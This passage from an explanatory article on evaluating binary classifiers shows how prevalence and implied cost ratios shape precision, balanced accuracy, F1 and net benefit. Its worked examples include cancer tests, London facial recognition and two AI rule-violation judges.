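| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 0.90 |

Nine in ten alarms are true at 50% prevalence, but only one in twelve is true at 1%. The classifier distinguishes the classes equally well in both cases, but at 1% there are 9,900 negative cases it can wrongly flag and only 100 positive cases to find. Plain accuracy doesn't reflect this change either, since it is also 0.90 in every row.

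The general formula is

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

The odds that an alarm is true equal the odds of the positive class, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. That ratio is 9 for this classifier. At 1% prevalence the odds of the positive class are 1 to 99, so the odds that an alarm is true are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

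Precision thus depends on the *ratio* of two rates, while J and balanced accuracy depend on the *difference* between them. When the false positive rate is small, halving it doubles the ratio and hardly changes the difference. Three classifiers can therefore have the same balanced accuracy of 0.90 and produce very different workloads. These are the results for 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
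|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.81 | 99 | 1,881 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.81 | 0.99 | 81 | 99 | 45% |

Which of the three is best depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with that of a false alarm.

Even when a test has excellent balanced accuracy, most of its positive results can be wrong if the condition is rare. Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, describe an HIV blood test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.99. Among people who inject drugs in Brazil, about 23% of whom have HIV, a positive result is right 95% of the time. In the general population, where they put prevalence at 0.24%, it is right about 14% of the time, so doctors have to confirm it with another test.

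### Facial recognition in London

Police in London use a classifier to detect a much rarer event, a wanted person walking past a camera. Live facial recognition compares each passing face with a list of wanted people and alerts officers if the similarity reaches a threshold. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. The system raised 10 false alerts, a false positive rate of about one in 300,000. The force's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for a similar number of faces.

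POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%. The alerts led to 962 arrests. Only about one face in 1,450 produced a true alert, so this precision required a very low rate of false alerts. With a specificity of 99.9%, the system would have raised about 3,000 false alerts and its precision would have fallen to about 41%, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.0005 lower.

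These figures do not include the wanted people who walked past without an alert, so the sensitivity on the street is unknown and nobody can compute the actual balanced accuracy from these figures.

In February 2026 the British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at London railway stations, using NEC's NeoFace software (Public Sector Executive, *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*). NEC also supplies the Metropolitan Police (Biometric Update, *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*). By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). By late September they had scanned more than 500,000 faces, at a cost of £320,000,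 with one false match and no arrests directly from the system (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026).

One false match in 500,000 faces is slightly better than the Metropolitan Police's false match rate. But at that force's rate of true alerts, 330,000 faces would have produced about 230 true alerts, and the trial had none. Either very few people on the railway police's list passed the cameras, or the cameras missed them. The first explanation is plausible, because the Metropolitan Police choose areas with more crime and prevalence also depends on who is on the list. But the published figures don't include the sensitivity, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

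### Restating a test result for another prevalence

Most test sets contain a larger share of positive cases than the places where people will use the classifier. A buyer can adjust for this with the sensitivity, the specificity and an estimate of the local prevalence. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, set out the method for models that predict from a molecule's structure whether it is toxic, for example. For N cases at the new prevalence π, the four counts are:

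- TP = sensitivity × π × N
- FN = (1 − sensitivity) × π × N
- TN = specificity × (1 − π) × N
- FP = (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × N

Any measure that comes from the four counts can then be computed afresh. In the ADNEX test, 48.5% of the women had a malignant tumour. For a clinic where 10% do, the results become:

| Measure | In the test (48.5%) | Restated for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.954 |
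| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.675 |
| Precision | 0.716 | 0.229 |
| Cancers among women with a negative label | 6.3% | 0.8% |

A positive label now means much less and a negative label is more reassuring, and balanced accuracy shows neither change.

Guesné and colleagues treat balanced accuracy as the accuracy a classifier would have if half the cases were positive. They propose recalculating other measures for the same 50% prevalence, so that researchers can compare results from test sets with different class mixes. Their main example is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between true and predicted classes, which many researchers trust on unbalanced data. In one invented case, a model stops making predictions for molecules unlike those it was built on. Its sensitivity rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and its specificity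 from 0.85 to 0.89. But its Matthews coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.38, because positives make up 90% of the remaining molecules, compared with 60% of the original set. Recalculated for 50% prevalence, the coefficient rises from 0.54 to 0.61, reflecting the gains in sensitivity and specificity.

A common reference prevalence of 50% is sensible for comparing models, but the results are a poor guide to what a user can expect where positives are rare. Users can estimate that by putting their own prevalence into the same formulas.

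The four counts are enough only if each case keeps its predicted label, but when a classifier estimates probabilities, there is a good reason to change some labels. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) adjust the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds for each case by the ratio of the new class odds to the old. If ADNEX's estimates matched the true frequencies in the test, an estimate of 10% would correspond to a risk of about 1.3% in the clinic where one tumour in ten is malignant. To keep flagging women at a true risk of 10%, the clinic would have to raise the threshold on the original scale to about 49%. Sensitivity would fall and specificity would rise, but calculating by how much requires the score of every test case. Each positive case is then weighted by new prevalence / old prevalence, here 0.21, and each negative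 case by (1 − new prevalence) / (1 − old prevalence), here 1.75.

### When restating fails

All of these calculations assume that only the proportions of the classes differ between the test and the new clinic, which statisticians call label shift. Malignant tumours in the clinic must resemble those in the test, and likewise for benign tumours. Lee and colleagues need the same assumption to reuse a judge's error rates on new data.

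Flores and colleagues explain that this assumption is reasonable when the class causes the features that the classifier uses, as a disease causes symptoms. If a disease becomes more common but is otherwise unchanged, more patients have the same symptoms. The assumption is poor when the features influence the class, as in many forecasts of future illness.

Take an invented rule that predicts a heart attack for everyone over 60. Suppose that 10% of people over 60 and 1% of younger people have one, in two towns of 1,000 people that differ only in age:

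| | Younger town | Older town |
|---|---|---|
| People over 60 | 200 | 600 |
| Heart attacks | 20 + 8 = 28 | 60 + 4 = 64 |
| Sensitivity | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% |

Here precision stays the same and balanced accuracy changes. Adjusting the younger town's results to the older town's prevalence of 6.4% would give a precision of 21%, more than twice the true figure.

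The assumption can also fail because one class contains different kinds of cases. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved black people, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten alerts are few, but even if half of the faces had belonged to black people, chance alone would produce eight or more only about one time in 18. If the system misidentifies people from some groups more often than others, its false positive rate will depend on the makeup of the crowd, even when the share of wanted people stays the same. One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each kind of case and weight them by each kind's share of the new population. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar for judges whose errors depend on the length of an answer.

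Rare classes pose another difficulty even where the assumption holds, because precision depends on a false positive rate too small for an ordinary test to measure. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 1,000 negative cases could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If one case in 1,500 is positive and the classifier finds every positive case, its precision could be anything from 18% to 100%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 300,000, a tester would need about 900,000 negative cases with no false alarms.

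## Priority between classes: the cost ratio hidden in each score

Precision is the share of alarms that are true, but users still have to decide whether the true alarms justify the false ones. That depends on priority, meaning how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The cost ratio is the harm of one missed positive divided by the harm of one false alarm. If a missed cancer is as bad as nine unnecessarily extensive operations, the ratio is 9.

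With c for the cost ratio, the total harm of a classifier's errors, counted in false alarms, is

harm = c × FN + FP.

Dividing this by the number of cases gives the expected cost. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that accuracy and balanced accuracy are both special cases of expected cost, each with its own built-in costs. Anyone who ranks classifiers by either score is therefore choosing a cost ratio, even if they don't realize it.

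### What one more error costs

A miss lowers accuracy by as much as a false alarm does, so accuracy has a cost ratio of 1.

In balanced accuracy, sensitivity and specificity each make up half of the score. One more miss lowers sensitivity by 1 / (number of positive cases), and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1 / (number of negative cases). One miss therefore costs as much as

negative cases / positive cases = (1 − π) / π

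false alarms. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derived this result for Youden's J. It also holds for balanced accuracy, because the two measures rank classifiers in the same order.

| Test set | Prevalence | False alarms that equal one miss in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One positive in 100 | 1% | 99 |
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 1.8% | 54 |
| One positive in 12 | 8.3% | 11 |
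| One positive in 4 | 25% | 3 |
| ADNEX ovarian tumours | 48.5% | 1.06 |
| Three positives in 4 | 75% | 0.33 |

The accuracy paradox is a disagreement about this cost ratio. Finley's forecasts caught 28 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms, so they were better than never forecasting a tornado if a missed tornado is more than 72 / 28 ≈ 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. They were therefore worse than never forecasting one at a ratio of 1, and much better at a ratio of 54.

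The class mix of the test set determines the cost ratio in balanced accuracy, whatever the user's preferences. Smits finds it hard to imagine that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. In his invented example, a medical test has three possible cut-offs, each with the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups of 120 people. Judged by a chance-corrected score, the best cut-off for a user who minds both errors equally was the highest one at 25% prevalence and the middle one at 75%. J was highest at the middle cut-off in both groups because its cost ratio changed from 3 to one third between them.

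For ADNEX, both scores give a miss far less weight, relative to a false alarm, than doctors appear to. A surgeon who acts at a 10% risk of cancer accepts about nine false alarms to avoid one miss. On the 894 women in the test, a miss counts as much as 1 false alarm in accuracy and 1.06 in balanced accuracy.

### Why Youden called the errors equal

Other authors describe the ratio in J as 1 to 1. Smits quotes Youden's original paper as stating that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, a study of a short memory and thinking test for people with Parkinson's disease, describes J the same way and adds that equal weighting rarely suits clinical or research needs. Collot and colleagues list "equal importance to both classes" among the advantages of balanced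 accuracy.

These authors compare error rates, whereas Smits compares individual errors. In J, a percentage point of sensitivity has the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. But among 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, a point of sensitivity is one ill person and a point of specificity is 99 healthy people, so one missed patient counts as much as 99 false alarms. The two descriptions agree only when half of the cases are positive.

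Both calculations are correct, but users weighing consequences need Smits's version, because harm depends on the number of people misclassified rather than on the error rates. Youden knew that the two errors do different harm. According to Silveira and colleagues, he noted that a missed case is especially serious when delayed treatment changes the course of the disease, and that false positives use up resources meant for people who are ill. Silveira and colleagues conclude that which error matters more is a clinical question, not a statistical one.

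### Two judges and a price of four false alarms

Collot and colleagues give a real example in which the choice of score changes the winner. Two AI judges labelled the same kind of golden set, 1,000 responses with 83 violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found (TP) | 63 | 47 |
| Violations missed (FN) | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms (FP) | 133 | 69 |
| Harmless responses passed (TN) | 784 | 848 |
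| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

A team choosing by accuracy or F1 would pick B, while one choosing by balanced accuracy would pick A. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice because they want to compare how often AI models break a rule, and A preserves more of the difference between two models. Even for that purpose, A's advantage is slight because its additional false alarms add noise. When about 8% of responses are violations, A needs only about 2% fewer responses than B to detect the same difference.

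If each label triggers an action, A is better than B only if a missed violation is worse than four false alarms, because A finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. If each flag sends a response to a human reviewer and the violations are instructions for making weapons, A is better, because catching 16 more of them is worth 64 unnecessary reviews. If each false alarm blocks an answer that somebody needed and the violations are mild rudeness, B is better.

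Neither score raises this question. The cost ratio is 1 in accuracy and 11 in balanced accuracy, so the two fall on opposite sides of four whatever the violations are. With the harm formula, a team can work out the best option for every ratio, including the options of flagging nothing and flagging everything:

| Cost ratio | Option with the least harm |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Flag nothing |
| 1.5 to 4 | Judge B |
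| 4 to 39 | Judge A |
| Above 39 | Flag everything |

At a ratio of 1, which accuracy uses, B is better than A, but both are worse than having no judge. Flagging nothing produces 83 errors, compared with 105 for B and 153 for A.

The ratio of four extra false alarms to each additional violation found also depends on the golden set. If violations made up 1% of real traffic and the judges kept their error rates, A would find about 19 more violations than B in 10,000 responses and raise about 690 more false alarms, or 36 for each additional violation. Even at the golden set's 8.3%, the estimate is rough. The set has only 83 violations, and if the judges' errors are treated as independent, sampling error in the number of additional finds alone would allow a ratio from about 2 to 15. Collot and colleagues advise looking at the four counts as well as the score, since a safety team may want very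 high sensitivity.

### Scores with a less visible ratio

F1 also contains a cost ratio, but the ratio changes with the classifier. A judge that found 16 more violations than Judge B would have the same F1 as B if it also raised about 52 more false alarms, or 3.2 per additional violation. Judge A raises four per additional violation, slightly more than that, so B has the higher F1. *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (Hu and Dong, 2014) uses an approximation for small error rates to show that the ratio in F1 is close to 1 for a nearly perfect classifier. The ratio rises as the classifier gets worse. Ferrer attributes this to an odd property of F1: if two classifiers do the same total harm by F1's nominal costs, the one that labels more cases positive gets the higher F1, whether or not the additional labels are right.

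Using one rate alone is an extreme choice. Scoring by sensitivity alone means accepting any number of false alarms to find one more positive case, and scoring by specificity alone means accepting any number of misses to avoid one more false alarm.

AUC-ROC does not use a threshold, but a developer who uses it still makes a choice about cost ratios. Flores and colleagues show in their critique of classifier evaluation that AUC-ROC is equivalent to an average of expected harm over a particular distribution of cost ratios, so the developer accepts that distribution instead of a single ratio.

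### Putting the ratio into an accuracy score

H-accuracy lets users set a priority p for the positive class. With two classes and its other terms neutral, the score is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. Comparing one miss with one false alarm, as before, gives

cost ratio = p / (1 − p) × (1 − π) / π.

The weight applies to the rates, so the cost ratio it implies depends on the prevalence in the test set as well as the user's preference. Cabitza and Campagner suggest a p of 0.75 for users who clearly prefer sensitivity. This equals a cost ratio of 3 only when half of the cases are positive, as in their sample of knee scans. At 1% prevalence, the same weight makes one miss count as much as 297 false alarms. In the full MRNet collection, where 81% of the knees are abnormal, it makes a missed abnormality count only 0.7 times as much as a false alarm.

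To get the ratio they want, users must set p to cπ / (cπ + 1 − π). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and 1% of cases are positive, the correct p is 0.09. Few people would guess that a user who cares far more about misses has to give the positive class less than a tenth of the priority. An equivalent formula appears in Cabitza and Campagner's paper, in the passage linking H-accuracy to net benefit, but only as the last of several ways to choose p.

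Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, avoid the problem by weighting individual cases. Their weighted accuracy is

(c × TP + TN) / (c × positive cases + negative cases).

This score is 1 minus the harm done as a share of the greatest possible harm, so it ranks classifiers by total harm. It equals plain accuracy when c = 1 and, as Smits showed, balanced accuracy when c = (1 − π) / π. At a ratio of 4, both judges score 0.83, because a team has no reason to prefer either at that ratio.

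In practice, the harm of an error varies from case to case. A phone company, for example, loses more when it fails to notice that a high-paying customer is about to leave than when it misses a low-paying one. Lombardo and colleagues therefore simulated this problem and credit scoring, using customers' bills and incomes from public data sets. They varied the prevalence and the average cost ratio from 0 to 1, where the cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. They then ranked random sets of labels by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by actual cost.

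Weighted accuracy agreed well with actual cost almost everywhere, but J did so only where the cost ratio was near (1 − π) / π. Where errors on the common class cost more, plain accuracy did better than many measures designed for unbalanced classes.

Some of this agreement was inevitable, since weighted accuracy used the average costs and most other measures did not. But when 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than about 60% of revenue, weighted accuracy often ranked classifiers differently from actual cost. The cost then depended mainly on whether a classifier got those few customers right, which cannot be determined from a count of errors.

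Even with the right cost ratio, a weighted score can overstate a classifier's usefulness. With a ratio of 9, ADNEX has a weighted accuracy of 0.92, but treating every tumour as malignant would score 0.89. Ferrer recommends dividing a classifier's expected cost by that of the best constant answer, which here is "malignant". ADNEX's 20 missed cancers and 164 false alarms add up to 20 × 9 + 164 = 344 units of harm, compared with 460 for treating every tumour as malignant. Dividing 344 by 460 gives 0.75, so ADNEX does a quarter less harm than the best constant answer.

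### Asking the people affected

The most direct way to find a cost ratio is to ask people. The survey of doctors in Milan showed only which error they considered worse, but discrete choice experiments can estimate the ratio. Participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical tests that differ in a few characteristics, and researchers infer from the choices how much of one characteristic people would give up for another.

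*Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports one such experiment, in which 75 patients and 50 professionals chose between two kinds of CT scan for bowel cancer screening. The "enhanced" scan was 10 percentage points more sensitive, for either cancer or polyps, but less specific. For cancer, the median participant accepted a drop in specificity of up to 45 points. At a prevalence of 0.2%, that is 2,250 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. For polyps, at 25% prevalence, participants accepted a drop of 15 points. The paper converts this to 6 false alarms per additional polyp found, but the figure is 4.5 if the drop applies only to people without polyps.

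Balanced accuracy implies ratios of 499 and 3 for the same two conditions. In both cases it gives a miss less weight than these participants did, but it comes much closer than accuracy does.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to settle on one cost ratio. Patients accepted a drop of 85 points for cancer and professionals only 25, so a score based on patients' values would have more than three times the cost ratio of one based on professionals' values. A quarter of the participants did not trade at all in the cancer scenario. Participants may have thought in percentages, as Youden did. Giving up 45 points to gain 10 sounds like a ratio of 4.5 to 1, but people might refuse the trade if they pictured 2,250 healthy people and one patient.

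Newer experiments include harms that a cost ratio leaves out, such as overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have made the person ill. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as a true positive, so it raises every score described so far. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025) used a survey of 100 people to help reduce 13 characteristics of screening to four: false positives, false negatives, deaths and overdiagnosis. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, also included overdiagnosis when they asked two samples of the UK public to weigh benefits against harms.

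### Deriving the ratio from money, rankings or experts' errors

Where errors cost money, analysts can estimate the cost ratio from the consequences. If an auditor declares a company sound and it then goes bankrupt, creditors and shareholders may sue, while a wrong warning makes it harder for a healthy company to borrow. Lombardo and colleagues cite one estimate that a missed bankruptcy costs about 35 times as much as a false alarm, and another that it costs between 10 and 50 times as much.

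When such figures aren't available, they suggest having the user rank a few simple imaginary classifiers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are positive. A user might prefer a classifier that finds all 50 but wrongly flags 60% of the negatives to one that flags nothing. That user accepts 570 false alarms to avoid 50 misses, so the cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is at least 11.4. If the same user also prefers a classifier that is wrong about 60% of both classes to one that flags everything, they accept 30 misses to avoid 380 false alarms, so the ratio is at most 12.7.

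This range looks precise only because of the numbers in the question. If the question used 50% instead of 60%, the same rankings would give a range of 9.5 to 19. With 60% and a prevalence of 1%, they would give 59 to 66. Unless users change their rankings when the prevalence changes, the method brings back the dependence on prevalence that weighted accuracy was meant to remove.

Content moderation also has no financial records from which to calculate the cost of a mistake. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes using the agreement between human annotators as a rough cost for each comment. If they split 6 to 4 on whether a comment is toxic, either label is defensible, but if they agree 10 to 0, a wrong label is a clear failure. The paper argues that even approximate costs are more informative than uniform ones. But agreement measures how clear a case is, which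 may differ from how much harm a mistake does. For example, annotators may all agree about a mild insult but split over a veiled threat, even though mislabeling the threat could do more harm.

In the knee study, Cabitza and Campagner inferred priorities from the radiologists' results. They set p to the radiologists' average sensitivity divided by the sum of their average sensitivity and average specificity.

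The objection is that errors depend on skill as well as preference. Radiologists who dread missing a tear but find tears hard to see will have low sensitivity. The formula treats this as low concern about tears, so it gives the least weight to the class where they most need help. ADNEX provides a check, because its threshold corresponds to an intended cost ratio of 9. From its sensitivity of 0.954 and specificity of 0.643, the formula gives a p of 0.60, which is a cost ratio of 1.6 in that test set.

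Decision theory offers a better way to infer preferences from behaviour. An expert, like a model, can become more willing to call a case positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The point at which the expert stops shows how many extra false positives they accept to find one more true positive. To calculate that number, researchers need to know what sensitivity and specificity the expert would have achieved at other points, and what prevalence the expert assumed. They also need realistic stakes, which the knee study lacked.

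Cabitza and Campagner's remaining suggestion is to base p on the prevalence, π. If p equals π, the score is ordinary accuracy and the cost ratio is 1. For users who consider rare cases more important, they suggest 1 − π instead. Balanced accuracy already makes a miss (1 − π) / π times as bad as a false alarm, and setting p to 1 − π multiplies that ratio by the same factor again. At 1% prevalence, one miss then counts as much as 9,801 false alarms.

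### When a default is good enough

If nobody knows the costs, there are reasons to prefer balanced accuracy to accuracy as a default. Hu and Dong consider a measure suitable for unbalanced classes only if an error on the smaller class costs more than one on the larger. Of the twelve measures they studied, balanced error, balanced accuracy and three other averages of sensitivity and specificity meet this condition, while accuracy, F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient do not. The condition is often reasonable, since people usually build classifiers to find rare things that matter. But cost ratios of 2 and 99 both meet it, so it cannot justify the particular ratio that balanced accuracy takes from prevalence.

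Smits describes two medical settings in which that value at least moves in the right direction. When a health system screens a population where few people are ill, a positive result usually leads only to a doctor's visit, so false alarms do little harm and high sensitivity is desirable. High specificity matters more when most of those tested are ill, because a positive result may lead directly to an invasive procedure. J favours sensitivity in the first setting and specificity in the second. Smits therefore objects to using J automatically, but accepts it where its ratio suits the setting.

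A stronger defence is that the cost of a miss might grow as positives become rarer. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that this happens in financial supervision and engineering, where the effective cost of a miss is roughly proportional to 1/π. In that case a fixed weight on each rate is correct. This is plausible when a supposedly safe borrower defaults, since the default alarms supervisors because it is so unusual. But Nikolopoulos asserts the relationship without measuring it, and it does not apply to Smits's oncologist, because a missed lung cancer harms the patient just as much where the disease is common.

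Another option is to avoid choosing a single ratio. Smits points out that developers do not need a cut-off early in their work on a test and can use AUC-ROC to see whether the test distinguishes the classes at all. Lombardo and colleagues average weighted accuracy over a range of plausible ratios, which makes the assumption about the ratio explicit.

Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007), in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, reject the objection that experts will never agree on a cost ratio. They recommend calculating the ratio implied by the proposed sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, then checking whether it is absurd. Their example is a blood test for colon cancer in a population where 300 people in 100,000 have the disease, and they assume that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If researchers supply neither prevalence nor costs, statistical packages use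 a default rule that amounts to a ratio of 332 here.

Agreement on costs is possible in at least one field. Ferrer reports that researchers in speaker verification, the task of confirming who is speaking, routinely use expected cost with stated costs, as do the regular evaluations by the US standards institute NIST. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends the same for every classification task. Choosing between two classifiers requires even less agreement. A team choosing between Collot and colleagues' judges doesn't need to know whether a missed violation is as bad as 10 false alarms or 30, because judge A is better in both cases if the team's traffic resembles the golden set.

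## Net benefit: scoring a classifier by the decisions it leads to

Users need a cost ratio first to decide how high a probability must be before they act on it, and then to compare two sets of labels. Net benefit uses the same ratio for both purposes and gives the result in units a doctor can picture, such as cancers found per 100 patients.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose that a patient has a disease with probability p. If she has it, treatment does her an amount of good, B, compared with no treatment. If she doesn't have it, treatment does her an amount of harm, H. On average, treating her does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The decision threshold t is the probability at which the two are equal:

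t / (1 − t) = H / B.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the same derivation in terms of profit and loss. The good that treatment does an ill patient is also what she loses if the classifier misses her, so B / H is the cost ratio c, and

t = 1 / (1 + c).

A surgeon who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessarily extensive operation should therefore choose the extensive operation when the risk of cancer is 10% or more. A surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to nine false alarms per cancer found. The ratio reaches nine only for patients exactly at the threshold, because among ten women who each have a 10% risk, on average one has cancer and nine don't. Most women above the threshold have a much higher risk, so ADNEX raised only 0.4 false alarms per cancer found in its test.

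The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If women with a predicted risk of 10% really have a 20% risk, a surgeon who follows the model is acting at a threshold she did not choose.

### The formula

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a measure that includes the consequences of decisions but requires no data beyond the test set. They defined

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t),

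where n is the number of cases tested. The factor t / (1 − t) is an exchange rate that converts false alarms into true positives. The idea is old. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *Decision curve analysis*, cite Peirce's 1884 article on the tornado forecasts as the classic source of the approach.

For ADNEX at 10%, the exchange rate is 1/9:

414 / 894 − (164 / 894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

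Per 100 women, the model found 46 cancers and raised 18 false alarms. The false alarms together did as much harm as two missed cancers, so the result is as good as finding 44 cancers with no false alarms.

Misses don't appear in the formula, but they still count, because every missed case is one true positive fewer. The formula is equivalent to

net benefit = π − (c × FN + FP) / (c × n).

The expression in the first brackets is the total harm, which was 344 units for ADNEX at a cost ratio of 9. At a given threshold, a classifier with less total harm therefore has a higher net benefit. A classifier that makes no errors has the maximum net benefit, which equals the prevalence.

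### Two policies that need no classifier

A net benefit of 0.443 means little until we know what the surgeons could have achieved without the model. They could have treated no one as having cancer, or everyone. Treating no one produces no true positives and no false alarms, so its net benefit is always 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of

π − (1 − π) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive when the threshold is below the prevalence and negative when it is above. Treating everyone is therefore the better default at thresholds below the prevalence, and treating no one is better at thresholds above it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) accordingly uses the difference between the model and the better default as its measure of usefulness.

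Either default can be the one to beat. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* (2026) tested a model for a complication of aneurysm repair. At a 20% threshold, treating everyone had a net benefit of −4.0 per 100 patients, so the model's 6.7 and 5.9 in two validation sets had to beat only 0. For ADNEX at 10%, the default to beat is the advanced operation for everyone:

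434 / 894 − (460 / 894) × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428.

A decision curve shows the comparison at many thresholds. To draw one, an analyst picks a threshold, labels every case by it, computes the net benefit with the matching exchange rate, and repeats this for other thresholds. As the threshold rises, fewer cases get a positive label and each false alarm subtracts more from the net benefit. The plot also has a line for each default, and the model is worth using where its curve lies above both.

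### Why a balanced accuracy of 0.80 can mean a modest gain

The next table compares the two defaults with ADNEX and with an adjusted version of it, all at the 10% threshold.

| Policy | Cancers found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced operation for no one | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Advanced operation for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.50 | 0.428 |
| ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.80 | 0.443 |
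| ADNEX with adjusted probabilities | 427 | 269 | 0.70 | 0.444 |

ADNEX's net benefit is only 0.014 higher than that of operating on everyone. The model spared 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation and missed 20 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared operations, leaving 116, or 13 per 100 women. By this measure, the model is as good as a policy that avoids 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women and misses no cancers. In practice, surgeons who followed the model would perform 33 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women and miss about two cancers.

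In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend this conversion whenever the usual practice is to treat everyone. The quick way is to divide the gain in net benefit by t / (1 − t).

The gain is modest because operating on everyone is already a good policy when nearly half of the women have cancer and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this, since it is 0.50 for both default policies, operating on everyone and operating on no one. Youden's J, which rescales balanced accuracy so that a useless classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, is 0.60 for ADNEX. Relative utility instead divides the gain over the better default by the largest possible gain. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* gives one formula for thresholds above the prevalence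 and another for thresholds below it. The second gives ADNEX 25%, the same as the earlier comparison of total harm.

In the last row of the table, net benefit and the two accuracy scores move in opposite directions. The test group had 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so Van Calster and colleagues adjusted ADNEX's probabilities to fit the group. At the same threshold, the adjusted model found 13 more cancers and raised 105 more false alarms. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and balanced accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. But net benefit rose very slightly, because if finding one cancer is worth nine false alarms, finding 13 is worth 117.

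In some fields, few developers check for a gain of this kind. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of machine learning models in heart surgery, found that decision curves were rare. A large comparison that did use them, based on a national database, found that the models had a modest advantage over the established risk score.

### How a classifier can do harm

A classifier is harmful, in this sense, when patients would do better under one of the defaults. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, reduces the question to two comparisons:

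- The classifier is better than treating no one if its precision is higher than the threshold.
- It is better than treating everyone if the share of positives among the cases it labels negative is lower than the threshold.

ADNEX easily meets the first condition, with a precision of 72% against a threshold of 10%. It meets the second by a much smaller margin, since 6.3% of the women it labelled negative had cancer.

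For Finley's tornado forecasts, the first condition again gives a minimum cost ratio of 2.6, and the second gives a maximum of 117. A tornado followed 0.85% of his all-clears, so people who would take precautions at an even lower risk, those with a cost ratio above 117, should have taken them every day.

Incorrect probabilities are a common cause of harm. If a model's estimates are too low, people whose true risk is above the threshold go untreated, and the second condition may fail. If the estimates are too high, people receive treatment that their risk doesn't justify, and the first may fail. AUC-ROC can't detect either error, because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every estimate by ten leaves AUC-ROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would then hear that his risk was 4% and probably decline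 a biopsy.

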